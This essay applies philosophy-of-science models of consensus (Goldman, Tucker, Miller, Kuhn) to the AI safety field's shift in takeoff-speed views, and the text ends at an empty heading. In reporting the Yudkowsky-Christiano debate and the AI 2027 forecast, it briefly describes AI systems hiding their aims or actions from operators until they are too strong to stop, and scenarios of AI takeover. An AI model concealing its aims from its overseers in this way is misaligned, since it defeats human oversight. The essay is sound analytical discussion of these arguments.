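# Evidence or fashion: sociology-of-science models applied to AI safety's views on takeoff speed

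## How AI safety's takeoff views shifted, and how insiders explain it

AI safety is the research field concerned with keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, including the loss of human control over the future. One of its oldest disputes is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In its early years, many in the field expected this period to be short and abrupt. Between roughly 2016 and 2021, a good part of the field came to expect a more gradual takeoff, with years of powerful and disruptive AI before any system that far surpasses humans in every area.

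People who lived through this shift disagree about what caused it. Some attribute it to better arguments, and others to newcomers, deference to respected colleagues, or the silence of the side that lost ground. The field also depends on a few funders, which raises the suspicion that funding played a part. The cause affects how much an outsider can learn about AI from what AI safety researchers believe. Their agreement is informative if they would have kept their old view had the evidence been different, but if most of them moved because others already had, an outsider can learn little more from a hundred people agreeing than from the first handful.

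### Speed, warning and discontinuity

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these concerns to a wide audience, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock. A slow one takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed a different test in 2018: a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, so "slow" in this sense would still be the most violent economic change in history, and by Bostrom's clock it would count as moderate at most. (The several meanings of the phrase make it harder to tell whether there was ever a consensus.)

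One can apply Christiano's test to the past, as Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues did around 2020 for AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI. They took estimates of gross world product and looked for any period in which output doubled in *n* years without having earlier doubled in 4*n* years or fewer. They found one such doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC, and probably another between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the start of agriculture. The Industrial Revolution does not qualify. By this test, a fast takeoff would have almost no precedent, though the estimates for the two exceptions rest on little evidence.

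The definitions all concern how much warning the world gets. A fast takeoff is so short or abrupt that the world has little notice or time to respond, while a slow one follows years of visibly powerful but lesser AI. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes the practical stakes roughly as follows. If takeoff is fast, researchers have to work out how to make AI safe beforehand, without trial and error, and whoever builds the first such system controls the outcome. If it is slow, researchers can test systems somewhat below human level and governments can get involved, but nobody is in sole control, and influencing policy becomes a larger part of safety work.

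A discontinuity is a jump in capability well beyond what earlier progress suggested. People often confuse this with speed, but a takeoff can be fast without a discontinuity. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its growth is smooth but still shocks people. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper about it in a minor journal, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable.

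### From 2008 to 2021, and after

The dispute took its classic form in 2008, when the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated it in front of thousands of blog readers. Hanson expected AI to arrive like agriculture or industry, through many inventions over decades, each making the next easier. Yudkowsky expected that once researchers had roughly human-level AI, more computing power and the AI's own contributions would carry it to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Yudkowsky had co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, treats him and Bostrom as the two prominent researchers of the period. Yudkowsky and Bostrom reasoned about AI mostly in the abstract, as a rational agent that maximises expected value, so they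 had little need to say how anyone would build it.

*Superintelligence* is the best-known statement of the view that takeoff would be abrupt. Bostrom was less committed to that view than his reputation suggests, and some careful readers complain that he lists possibilities without saying which one he expects. But he took seriously the possibility that one late insight could take an AI directly from below human level to far above it.

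Christiano's "Takeoff speeds", published in February 2018, argued that before anyone builds an incredibly capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one with almost as big an impact. The world should therefore already be changing very quickly when the incredibly capable system arrives. Christiano found none of the reasons people had given for expecting a jump convincing. He thought the best was that humans have vastly more power over the world than chimpanzees despite a modest difference in brains. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI developers will select for usefulness at every step, and progress tends to be smooth on whatever people are actually optimising. AI Impacts, under Katja Grace, also argued against expecting a discontinuity at about the same time. Christiano wrote that many people in AI safety strongly disagreed with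 him and that he did not feel he understood their view.

A year later Tom Adamczewski, working at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that the argument for worrying about AI had also changed, even among people who kept worrying. He reads *Superintelligence* as combining a focus on the alignment problem (getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend), an assumption of discontinuity, and the conclusion that existential catastrophe is likely. Much of the argument depends on the discontinuity. Without a jump in capabilities, it is hard to see how a single system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, why engineers could not fix alignment by trial and error, or how an AI could hide its real aims until it was too strong to stop, since weaker systems would presumably try the same thing and be caught.

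Christiano and Grace still worried about alignment but no longer relied on a discontinuity. They argued that if AI systems spread through the economy before anyone solves the alignment problem, human values will gradually lose influence over events. Others turned to dangers unrelated to alignment, such as misuse, war between great powers, or competition that wears away what people value. Adamczewski observed that the newer arguments were much less worked out than the old one, and he called on researchers to say which of them actually motivated their work.

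It looks bad when a community replaces its premises but keeps its conclusion, and it may be bad. The same thing could also happen if several independent arguments had supported the conclusion all along. One reader of Adamczewski's analysis suggested a third possibility, that the group's boundary had moved, since some people surely feared the misuse of AI in 2010 but nobody then counted them as part of the field.

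Yudkowsky's point-by-point reply to "Takeoff speeds" came in September 2021, three and a half years after the post. In the transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he largely grants the first step and attacks the second. He says there is always some precursor if one looks hard enough, but a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. For example, he says, no cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin had most of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also argues that an AI that can hide 95% of what it does from its operators will lie low, while one that can hide everything will act, and that regulation will keep moderately useful systems, such as self-driving cars, from having a visible effect on economic growth. His central expectation was that growth would stay at about 5% a year until the world abruptly ended. He thought Christiano had merely explained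 away the awkward case of chimps and humans and then gone back to his default intuition.

Christiano applied his general argument to self-improvement, replying that AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He was closer to the other side than the labels suggest, since according to Astral Codex Ten he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. *Timeline of AI safety* lists the publication of this and related conversations among the main events of late 2021.

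Opinion has shifted again since 2023, as the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces better AI systems, has returned to general discussion. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027 and an AI takeover by 2030. It drew about a million visitors in its first weeks. Forecasts like this combine elements of both sides of the old dispute. They include Yudkowsky's feedback loop, but it starts from systems that are already widely used and visibly powerful, as Christiano expected. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting, told 80,000 Hours that people's disagreements about AI now depend largely on how much AGI would speed up science, technology and physical production, and that the notion of AGI has become watered down as it has become mainstream. Whether the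 evidence from these years justified the idea's return is a separate question from whether evidence justified the earlier shift.

### What the insiders remember

The fullest testimony comes from a 2020 question-and-answer thread with Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He opened the thread after explaining in a podcast interview, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling. Someone asked him whether the effective altruism community, which supplies many of AI safety's people and much of its money, had made a mistake in how it came to prioritise AI risk.

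Garfinkel thought that something had gone wrong but was not sure what. He recalled that a few years earlier, people around him felt that the risk was very high and that AGI would probably come soon and suddenly. Some wondered whether to start a doctorate in machine learning (ML), since AGI might arrive before they finished. He was fairly confident that belief in discontinuous progress and very short timelines had declined over the following three years. He argued that new evidence could not be the whole explanation, because many of the arguments for continuity could have appeared more than a decade before, and some did. People also drew comfort from the difference between modern ML and older hand-programmed AI, but ML was already the dominant approach when Bostrom published his book. Elsewhere in the thread, Garfinkel called Christiano's 2018 post "pretty influential" and saw no clear reason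 why somebody could not have written it in the mid-2000s.

The record supports him on the age of the arguments. Astral Codex Ten describes "Takeoff speeds" as partly a revival of Hanson's 2008 case, and notes that Yudkowsky had gone through most of the historical analogies on both sides in a 2013 paper. But this may show less than it seems to, because an old argument is new to someone who has never seen it stated clearly, and anyone it then persuades is responding to reasons, even without new data.

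Garfinkel listed other possible explanations: people put too little effort into criticising the classic arguments in the years after *Superintelligence*, they deferred too much, they tended to underestimate how uncertain and optimistic prominent people really were, and less gloomy newcomers joined the field. He ended by saying he was still confused.

Max Daniel, who had moved in the same circles since 2016, replied that most of this did not match his experience. He said the main positions of 2020 were already recognisable in mid-2016, and no single view dominated. By the summer of 2017 he often heard, including from staff at key organisations, that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model". If he remembers correctly, the posts of February 2018 cannot have started the shift. They may have spread it, and their arguments may have circulated earlier, because much of the field's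 debate took place in private documents and conversations.

Daniel also claimed that nearly everyone he could think of who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one. In his account, the membership had changed instead. A younger generation had arrived with ML backgrounds and more sympathy for Christiano than for MIRI, and some of them had become prominent. He named Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel as examples, and called the change arguably "a largely sociological phenomenon".

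Shah replied that none of them had started out in ML. He had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed systems, Garfinkel was in international relations, and Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen ML-based safety work because they disagreed with MIRI's approach, so their views would have led them to ML rather than the other way round. He added that his own experience was closer to Garfinkel's and that he had in fact heard people worry about not finishing a doctorate in time, perhaps because he was in the San Francisco Bay Area and Daniel was in Europe. Daniel conceded the point about backgrounds but kept a weaker version of his impression that more people with ML training were coming in. The newcomers may well have shifted the average view, but their training does not explain what they believed.

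Garfinkel and Daniel both point to deference. Daniel recalled that in 2016 and 2017 people pored over cryptic second-hand remarks by supposed authorities, and that a rumour that "people at OpenAI had short timelines" caused a stir although nobody was sure which people or how short. In these stories, people deferred to alarming views. If the stories are typical, imitation sustained part of the older outlook, and some of the later shift could be people starting to think for themselves.

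A fourth account comes from a comment, apparently by Kokotajlo, under a post by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Kokotajlo favoured a faster takeoff than Christiano did. He suspected that the newer picture had spread partly through optimism bias and, more importantly, through a "win by default", because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had stopped arguing for their scenarios while Christiano wrote detailed posts laying out his. He did not believe that people had weighed all the arguments and found the newer picture more likely. He also blamed himself for planning a long rebuttal to Christiano and Grace and never writing it. He was mainly explaining a related change, in the kind of AI catastrophe people feared, and he admitted that he did not know how many people had changed their minds and how many were new.

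Proponents of sudden emergence were indeed slow to answer Christiano. Yudkowsky did not reply in full until 2021, and in Garfinkel's thread Kokotajlo said that he was interested in writing up the case for that view but doubted that it would change enough decisions to be worth the time. But nobody has shown that readers took the silence for a concession. Some may have found Christiano's argument convincing on its own.

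### Several causes, one outcome

All of these accounts predict the shift in AI safety's average view towards slow takeoff. Good arguments would have produced it, but so would people copying their colleagues. Recruiting people who already held the slower view would also have produced it, even if nobody changed their mind. Asking people for their reasons is only of limited help in distinguishing between these explanations, because someone who picked up a belief from colleagues will usually have picked up the arguments for it too, and will sincerely cite them.

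To tell the explanations apart one needs what can be called a signature: an observation that is more probable under one explanation than under another. The likelihood ratio measures how strong a signature is. It is the probability of the observation under the first explanation divided by its probability under the rival, and it enters into Bayes' rule like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

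Two possible explanations for a shift in the average view are persuasion (individuals changed their minds) and replacement (the membership changed). Suppose someone starts by thinking them equally likely, with odds of 1 to 1. If a shift had a probability of 0.9 under either explanation, the ratio of the probabilities is 1, and learning that the average moved leaves the odds unchanged. Now suppose a researcher finds that most people who were active in both 2016 and 2021 gave the same answer both times. If this had a probability of 0.1 under persuasion and 0.5 under replacement, the ratio is 0.2, the odds fall to 1 to 5, and the probability of persuasion drops from a half to a sixth. Someone who started at 3 to 1 in favour of persuasion would end at 3 to 5, or a little under 40%. The figures are invented, but they show that only the second observation helps decide between the explanations,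 because it is more probable under one than the other.

Daniel's recollection is an informal version of that second observation. It is weaker evidence because he saw only part of the field and people tend to remember their past opinions as closer to their present ones than they were. Even a strong result would show only who moved the average, not whether the newcomers had reached their view by weighing arguments or by absorbing it from the people who recruited them.

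Likelihood ratios from several observations can be multiplied only if the observations are independent given each explanation. Three unconnected witnesses, each with a ratio of 2, would together multiply the odds by 8, but if two of them had learned their account from the third, the correct factor would be 2. The witnesses here are close to one another. Adamczewski thanked both Daniel and Shah for help with his 2019 analysis and credited many of its ideas to Garfinkel.

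## Consensus as a response to evidence

The simplest explanation of the shift is that people looked at the reasons for expecting a gradual takeoff and found them good. If so, outsiders can rely on their agreement without checking the reasons themselves. Philosophers who study how groups acquire knowledge disagree about when that is safe.

The case for trusting agreement usually begins with a theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and their errors are unrelated. The majority will then be right about 98% of the time. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, points out that it is unclear which real groups satisfy these assumptions, or how one would find out. Some of the philosophers he reviews argue more modestly that science is the most reliable route to the truth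 we have and that lay people have nothing better to trust. But this argument applies only to fields that already work as sciences should, and whether AI safety was one is part of the dispute.

### What another expert's agreement is worth

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers whether a novice who hears two experts disagree should side with the one more colleagues support. Goldman is wary of counting supporters. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone, just as a rumour does not become more credible when another person repeats it.

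His argument uses the likelihood ratio. Let H be the claim in dispute, and let X and Y be two experts who both believe it. Learning this multiplies the odds on H by

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

The left-hand bracket is the value of X's opinion alone, and the right-hand bracket is what Y adds. If Y follows X blindly, Y agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the right-hand bracket is 1 divided by 1 and Y adds nothing. Y also adds nothing by following X only 80% of the time, or 40%, provided the rate is the same whether H is true or false. Y's agreement adds support for H only if Y is more likely to agree with X when H is true than when it is false.

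The strength of a consensus as evidence depends heavily on how independent its members' judgments are. Ten independent judges, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, so someone who began at even odds should end up 99.9% sure. If nine of the ten copy the first, the odds are only 2 to 1, or 67%, and another hundred copyists would not change them. In a mixed case, the first judge might contribute a factor of 2 and each of the other nine a factor of 1.1, which gives odds of about 4.7 to 1, or 82%. A group can therefore lose most of its value as evidence well before its members copy one another completely. A small group can also outweigh a large one. Three independent dissenters with a ratio of 2 each have a combined weight of 8 to 1, which is more than any number of people copying a single judge with the same ratio.

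According to Goldman, Y can become partly independent of X in two ways. Y can bypass X, for example by running a separate experiment, or Y can listen to X's reasons, look for flaws that X never considered, and agree only after finding none. Nobody can run an experiment on takeoff, so AI safety researchers mostly have to rely on critical reading. A researcher who tried hard to break the argument of "Takeoff speeds" and failed adds some independent support for it, while one who found it well written and already respected Christiano adds very little. An outsider can't tell which researcher is which from the fact that both now expect a slow takeoff.

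Coady, in *When experts disagree*, denies that dependent opinions are always worthless and says that Goldman's proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. If people chose their guru because they had seen him be right before, for example, the size of his following may give a newcomer some evidence of his reliability. This could well apply to AI safety, where many researchers know each other's work closely. But a large following would then be a reason to trust Christiano in general, and would not show that anyone had checked this particular argument.

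Goldman's test may also penalise healthy science. Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, objects that people who deliberate together and divide up the work become dependent on one another, yet often reach better-supported conclusions than they would have alone. However, in the psychological studies Miller cites, public discussion sometimes leads groups to converge on the truth and sometimes makes them more extreme.

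### Can separate biases add up to agreement?

Aviezer Tucker, a philosopher of history, looks at the variety of the group instead of the independence of each member. In *The epistemic significance of consensus* (2003), he treats a consensus as an event that needs explaining. People may agree because they share knowledge, because somebody coerced them, or because they share an interest or a bias. He argues that shared knowledge becomes the better explanation when the consensus is uncoerced, large and "uniquely heterogeneous", meaning that the people who agree have nothing else in common that would explain their agreement. Soviet biologists' support for Lysenko's theories was coerced, since dissenters risked the Gulag. Agreement on Darwinian evolution is heterogeneous, because it includes secular people and believers of many faiths.

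Tucker's remarks on how large a group in agreement should be are awkward for AI safety. In a passage from his 2004 book that Godfrey (2025) quotes in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, he imagines four scientists who agree about a problem that only they work on. They might be a professor, her assistant, a former student, and a junior colleague who needs her vote for tenure. Tucker thinks that hundreds of people spread across places, institutions and professions are usually enough. If only a handful of experts can judge a question, they may well know the answer, but outsiders cannot infer this from their agreement and have to follow the reasoning.

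The philosopher Miriam Solomon doubts that even a large and varied group is safe from bias. In *Social Empiricism* (2001), she calls whatever inclines a scientist towards a theory a "decision vector". Some vectors are empirical, such as being impressed by a theory's successful predictions. Non-empirical ones include pride, ideology and a taste for simplicity. She argues that different people's non-empirical vectors can happen to favour the same theory, so that a community agrees on it even though a rival has successes of its own. Solomon finds bias in the 1960s consensus on plate tectonics, the 1950s consensus that the nucleus dominates the cell, and the agreement around 1930 on the Copenhagen interpretation of quantum mechanics.

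Tucker finds such coincidences too improbable to explain much. Suppose a field has five factions, each with its own bias, and each bias has a 50% chance of leading its faction to accept some claim. The chance that all five accept it is about 3%. If shared knowledge has a 60% chance of producing the same agreement, the consensus favours knowledge over bias by about 19 to 1. The figures are invented, but they follow Tucker's reasoning that an explanation gets worse as it requires more separate biases.

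Miller replies that biases often push people toward the same view. If the 50% in the example is raised to 90%, the chance of unanimity becomes 59%, so consensus is no longer informative. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess acid caused peptic ulcers, when the main cause was a bacterium. Miller gives several separate reasons why the error lasted. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria to survive, and drug companies earned more from long-term antacids than they would from a single course of antibiotics. (This is an imperfect example of bias, because the belief about acidity was a reason, though a mistaken one, and the philosopher Paul Thagard holds that the bacterial theory was not a coherent explanation until the 1980s.) Miller adds that we can't simply assume knowledge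 makes consensus likely, since people who know the truth may still quarrel or misunderstand each other.

He also objects that Tucker's calculation concerns complete agreement, which is improbable on any account. If each of 100 people has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all of them do is 0.6%, but the chance that at least 90 do is almost 99%. A consensus with a few marginalised dissenters is therefore easy to get. This is right, but the result depends much less on allowing some dissent than on the 95% figure, which assumes that people's biases lean in a common direction. If each person's biases were as likely to point one way as the other, 90 out of 100 would practically never agree by accident.

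Several motives may have drawn different people towards the slower view of takeoff. A gradual takeoff is a more comfortable prospect than a sudden one, gives more to do to people who like testing existing systems or advising governments, and probably sounds less strange to colleagues in machine learning. Other motives favoured the faster view, such as the sense of importance that comes with believing that a few people must solve the problem in advance. Nobody has measured which motives had more influence, so Tucker's argument gives little reassurance here.

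Solomon's standard is much stricter than his. She thinks researchers should be spread across theories in proportion to each theory's empirical success, so a consensus is justified only when one theory has all of that success. Until then, she considers dissent healthy, and in *Consensus in Science* (2001) she argues that science has often progressed without consensus. Oreskes replies in *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008) that arguably no theory in history has met this standard, not even plate tectonics, which Solomon treats as her ideal case. If so, the standard cannot help an outsider decide whom to trust, but the objection does not undermine the idea of keeping researchers on every theory that has had some success.

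### Knowledge as the best explanation

Miller tries to keep what is right in Tucker's approach. He relies on inference to the best explanation, as when we hear squeaks in the kitchen, find chewed cheese and a hole under the cupboard, and conclude that there is a mouse. In the same way, we may conclude that a group's consensus rests on knowledge if knowledge explains it better than the alternatives do. He wants to exclude three alternatives. The group may have been lucky, like someone who reads the right time off a broken watch. It may have been systematically misled. Or its members may have agreed because agreement was useful. In 1956, for example, leading American geneticists issued a joint report on atomic radiation that hid major disagreements about safe doses, because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim the subject and that the public could not cope with uncertainty.

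Miller proposes three conditions, each a matter of degree:

- **Social calibration.** The members use the same evidential standards, formalism and basic picture of what they are studying. They can differ on deeper interpretation, as physicists do about quantum mechanics, but vague key terms rule a consensus out.
- **Apparent consilience of evidence.** Several kinds of evidence seem to support the conclusion, and nobody is ignoring or suppressing evidence that seems to contradict it.
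- **Social diversity.** The people who agree differ in background, employer, financial ties and anything else that might bias them.

He defends the last condition with a thought experiment. Suppose scientists agree that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, and both epidemiological and chemical studies support them. We then learn that tobacco companies funded all the studies. The evidence looks as varied as before, but the funding now explains the consensus better than knowledge does. Goldman cites a real example of this kind of influence, a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The philosopher Jacob Stegenga disagrees with Miller about diversity. By Miller's account, Stegenga thinks that rigorous methods of assessing evidence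 can substitute for a diverse membership, and that too much diversity makes it harder to hold everyone to a common assessment.

A consensus that fails these conditions may still be correct, and its members may have excellent reasons for their view. On Miller's account, failure means only that their agreement adds nothing to those reasons.

### The reasons offered for slow takeoff

Christiano's central argument for a slow takeoff was that a slightly worse AI will come before an incredibly capable one, because the lesser system would also be valuable and developers would have an incentive to build it. His 2018 post also took up several arguments for a jump besides the comparison of humans with chimpanzees. One was that AI might be missing a single crucial insight, to which Christiano replied that single insights rarely have such large effects right away. Another was that a system might cross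 a threshold of generality, below which it can do little and above which it can learn almost anything. He replied that if generality is so valuable, developers will build slow and expensive general systems before good ones.

AI Impacts approached the question through the history of technology. Because large jumps are rare, it started from a low base rate, then asked whether any argument specific to AI justified a much higher estimate, and found none convincing. By 2020 it had also collected ten historical events, including the nuclear bomb, that each produced a robust jump worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate on at least one measure. The list shows that large jumps do happen, but ten is a small number given how many technologies there have been.

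Machine learning seemed to fit this picture. Bostrom's scenario of one late insight is easier to imagine if intelligence is a program that somebody has to get right. Modern systems instead learn through training, and they tend to improve with more computing power and data. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that the prediction errors of language models fell smoothly, along a power law, as model size, data and the computing power used in training grew. If developers can buy capability this way, one with a smaller budget should be able to build a weaker version of the best system. But a smooth fall in prediction error does not guarantee smooth effects on the world. There was also evidence on the other side. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero taught itself within days to play Go better than earlier champion programs, and Yudkowsky claimed the result as support for his position against Hanson.

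In the best evidence-led account of the shift, many people around 2014 expected a jump because of a few arguments that hardly anyone had examined in public. Christiano and Grace then examined those arguments and found them weaker than they had looked, while the history of technology and the behaviour of actual AI systems gave some independent reason to expect continuity. A sensible person would have moved towards slow takeoff without becoming certain of it. Christiano's own position, which gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, looks much like this.

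### How far the field met Miller's conditions

Social calibration was weak. People used "slow" and "fast" in several senses, and the two sides also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Christiano gave a lot of weight to trends and base rates, whereas Yudkowsky thought these were little help in predicting something as unusual as an AI that can improve itself. Those who favoured slow takeoff probably had more uniform standards, but a group can agree on standards more easily once the people who reject them have left.

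The evidence did seem to converge. Economic reasoning about incentives, the history of technology and trends in machine learning are different kinds of evidence, and Christiano openly addressed the main counterexample. However, Miller values varied evidence because different methods rest on different background assumptions, so one mistake cannot undermine them all. These lines of evidence share the assumption that advanced AI will behave like other technologies that people have worked hard to improve. If Yudkowsky is right that it will not, most of them will fail together.

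Social diversity was the weakest of the three. Few people argued about takeoff, many of them knew each other, and much of the field's money came from the same few places. Their training was more varied than Daniel had remembered, but that is less reassuring if, as Shah suspected, they chose their work because they already disagreed with MIRI. The best evidence of diversity is Hanson, who was outside the group and had no stake in Christiano's research programme. His view therefore counts for more than a colleague of Christiano's would, but he is only one person, and Christiano's argument partly revived Hanson's.

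By these criteria, outsiders in 2021 had little reason to defer to the field just because its members agreed. They could still have been persuaded by reading "Takeoff speeds" and AI Impacts' analyses, which is the approach Tucker recommends when there are few experts.

### A forecast with no repeated trials

It may be unfair to apply these standards, which come from sciences in which people repeat experiments, to a forecast about something that will happen at most once. This objection has some force against Solomon. No takeoff has occurred, so neither view of takeoff has any direct empirical success, and Solomon's rule of distributing researchers by success can barely be applied. At most, it suggests that both views should have kept some able defenders.

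Goldman's test still applies. A judge's expectation of a slow takeoff in 2018 is informative only if the judge was more likely to hold it in a world heading for a slow takeoff than in one heading for a fast takeoff. This requires that the evidence available in 2018 would have differed between those worlds. Christiano has grounds for thinking it would, since he expects future technologies to resemble past ones. Yudkowsky expected ordinary economic growth right up to the end, so on his view the years before a fast takeoff look much like the years before a slow one. If he is right, each judge's likelihood ratio is close to 1, and combining many judges adds little evidence. Ten independent judges with a ratio of 1.05 each give a combined ratio of only 1.6 to 1.

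Even good judges are limited by the evidence they share. Suppose everything known in 2018 favoured slow takeoff by 3 to 1. If ten careful people studied that evidence separately and all concluded in favour of slow takeoff, we would be surer that they had read it correctly. But their agreement could not justify odds above 3 to 1, because any misleading feature of the evidence would have misled all of them. A large consensus can be much stronger evidence in an experimental science, because another researcher can collect new data.

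Goldman thinks that an expert's past record may be the novice's best guide. The two sides of the takeoff debate can build such records by predicting smaller events along the way, but Yudkowsky and Christiano found it hard to agree on any. They settled on whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which Christiano gave less than 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores. This result favours Yudkowsky's forecast by a likelihood ratio of at least 2, about as much as one of the independent judges above, but it bears only indirectly on takeoff. Outsiders would need a record of many such bets before they could rely on it.

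Takeoff forecasts are also probabilities. Someone who gives fast takeoff a one-in-three chance is not refuted if it happens, and two people who both "expect slow takeoff" may give it probabilities of 55% and 95%. Miller's conditions are about accepting a theory, so they fit agreement on probabilities poorly.

The evidence-led account predicts that opinions changed most on the points the arguments addressed, and that contrary evidence could have changed them back. Garfinkel recalls that belief in sudden progress and belief in very short timelines declined together, which fits the first prediction slightly awkwardly. The case for a gradual takeoff gives no reason to think that AGI is far away, and if anything it implies that disruptive AI will arrive sooner. People may have had separate reasons for lengthening their timelines, but the joint decline of two such different beliefs looks a little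 more like a change of outlook than the result of one good argument.

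## Kuhn: consensus as a change of paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists seldom test their basic theories. They take them for granted and work within them. Occasionally their outlook changes and they replace the whole set, and Kuhn thought these changes were the great turning points of science. If something like this happened in AI safety, people may have come to expect a slow takeoff because they had begun to picture AI differently, even though nobody had refuted the case for a fast one.

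### Normal science, crisis and revolution

Kuhn originally defined a paradigm as an achievement that a whole field recognises and that gives it, for a time, model problems and solutions. Most research is what he calls normal science, which means solving the puzzles the paradigm sets. He compares the researcher to someone working on a chess problem, who tries another move when one fails and does not question the rules.

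In the eighteenth century, for instance, most chemists believed that burning bodies give off a substance called phlogiston. But metals gain weight when they burn. This was an anomaly, an observation that violates what the paradigm leads people to expect. Every theory has some anomalies, and scientists usually don't worry much about them. But if able scientists keep failing to explain one, the field may enter a crisis. According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, versions of the paradigm then multiply and the rules of puzzle-solving loosen. A revolution follows if a rival paradigm wins. Antoine Lavoisier proposed that burning bodies combine with oxygen, and most chemists agreed within a decade that his theory fitted the facts better, though Joseph Priestley never accepted it.

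In a postscript of 1969, Kuhn admitted that he had used "paradigm" in two senses. The broad one covers everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, values and techniques. The narrow one, which he thought deeper, covers only its exemplars, the worked problems from which students learn how to do the science. For example, Galileo saw a ball rolling down a slope as a kind of pendulum. Christiaan Huygens then treated a solid pendulum as many of Galileo's small ones joined together, and Daniel Bernoulli worked out how fast water leaves a tank by treating the water as a Huygens pendulum. Each solved a new problem by seeing it as similar to an old one, which he could not have done from a general law alone.

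People with different paradigms have trouble arguing with each other, and Kuhn called this incommensurability. They disagree about which problems a theory must solve. They also use the same words differently. Part of what Copernicus's critics meant by "earth" was something that stays put, so a moving earth sounded mad to them. And because the two sides have learned to see the world differently, a claim may seem obvious to one side even though it can't be demonstrated to the other.

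After a revolution, scientists can also stop asking questions that the old theory answered. The phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, and Lavoisier's chemistry did not. Chemists stopped asking why without having found a better answer, and took up questions of this kind again only in the twentieth century.

### Sharing values and still disagreeing

None of this means that scientists choose theories arbitrarily. Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, lists five things they look for:

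- accuracy, or agreement with experiments and observations
- consistency, both internally and with other accepted theories
- scope, meaning that the theory explains more than the facts that first inspired it
- simplicity
- fruitfulness, meaning that it leads to new findings

Kuhn thinks scientists share these standard criteria, but the criteria are vague and can conflict. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Johannes Kepler revised it more than sixty years after Copernicus died. It was also inconsistent with the accepted explanation of why stones fall, which required a stationary earth. Which system was simpler depended on the task. Copernicus needed one circle per planet to explain the rough pattern of its motion where Ptolemy needed two, but an astronomer calculating a planet's position on a given night did no less work with Copernicus's system. So two people could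 share all five criteria, know the same facts and still choose different theories.

Philosophers debated Kuhn's ideas at a colloquium in London in 1965, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* says helped to raise his profile among them. His critic Imre Lakatos complained that Kuhn had made scientific revolutions a matter of "mob psychology". The complaint is that if no argument can compel scientists to switch paradigms, only the pressure of the crowd can explain why they do.

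Kuhn called this a total misunderstanding. He held that scientists have good reasons for their choices, but that these reasons work as values, which guide a decision without dictating it. In the 1969 postscript he added that the resulting disagreement is useful because differences of temperament spread the risk. Science would cease if every scientist abandoned a theory at the first anomaly, and there would be few or no revolutions if nobody took a chance on a new theory.

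This is a better defence of scientists' rationality than of their conclusions. Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, objects that Kuhn's values have no epistemological grounding and therefore give only a minimal kind of objectivity. An outsider wants to know whether a theory is true, and Kuhn doesn't explain why simple or fruitful theories should be true more often.

Samir Okasha, another philosopher, thinks the values may not even produce a ranking. *Objectivity, ambiguity and theory choice* explains that he applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting, treating each value as a voter. Suppose accuracy ranks three theories A, B, C, simplicity ranks them B, C, A, and scope ranks them C, A, B. Then A beats B on two values out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two, so there is no winner. Arrow showed that every voting rule that meets a few reasonable conditions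 has some problem like this. But the theorem requires at least three options and uses only rankings, so it matters less if the choice is only between fast and slow takeoff, or if people can say how much more accurate one theory is than another.

Fruitfulness causes more trouble here. Kuhn says that scientists who adopt a new paradigm early are choosing how to do research, and have to bet on its future promise. That is a sensible way to choose a research programme but a poor way to choose a forecast. For example, a slow takeoff leaves researchers more to experiment on, which is a good reason to work on that scenario but doesn't make it more likely. Someone who spends years on a scenario because it is tractable may easily forget that tractability isn't evidence for it.

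### What a paradigm change should look like

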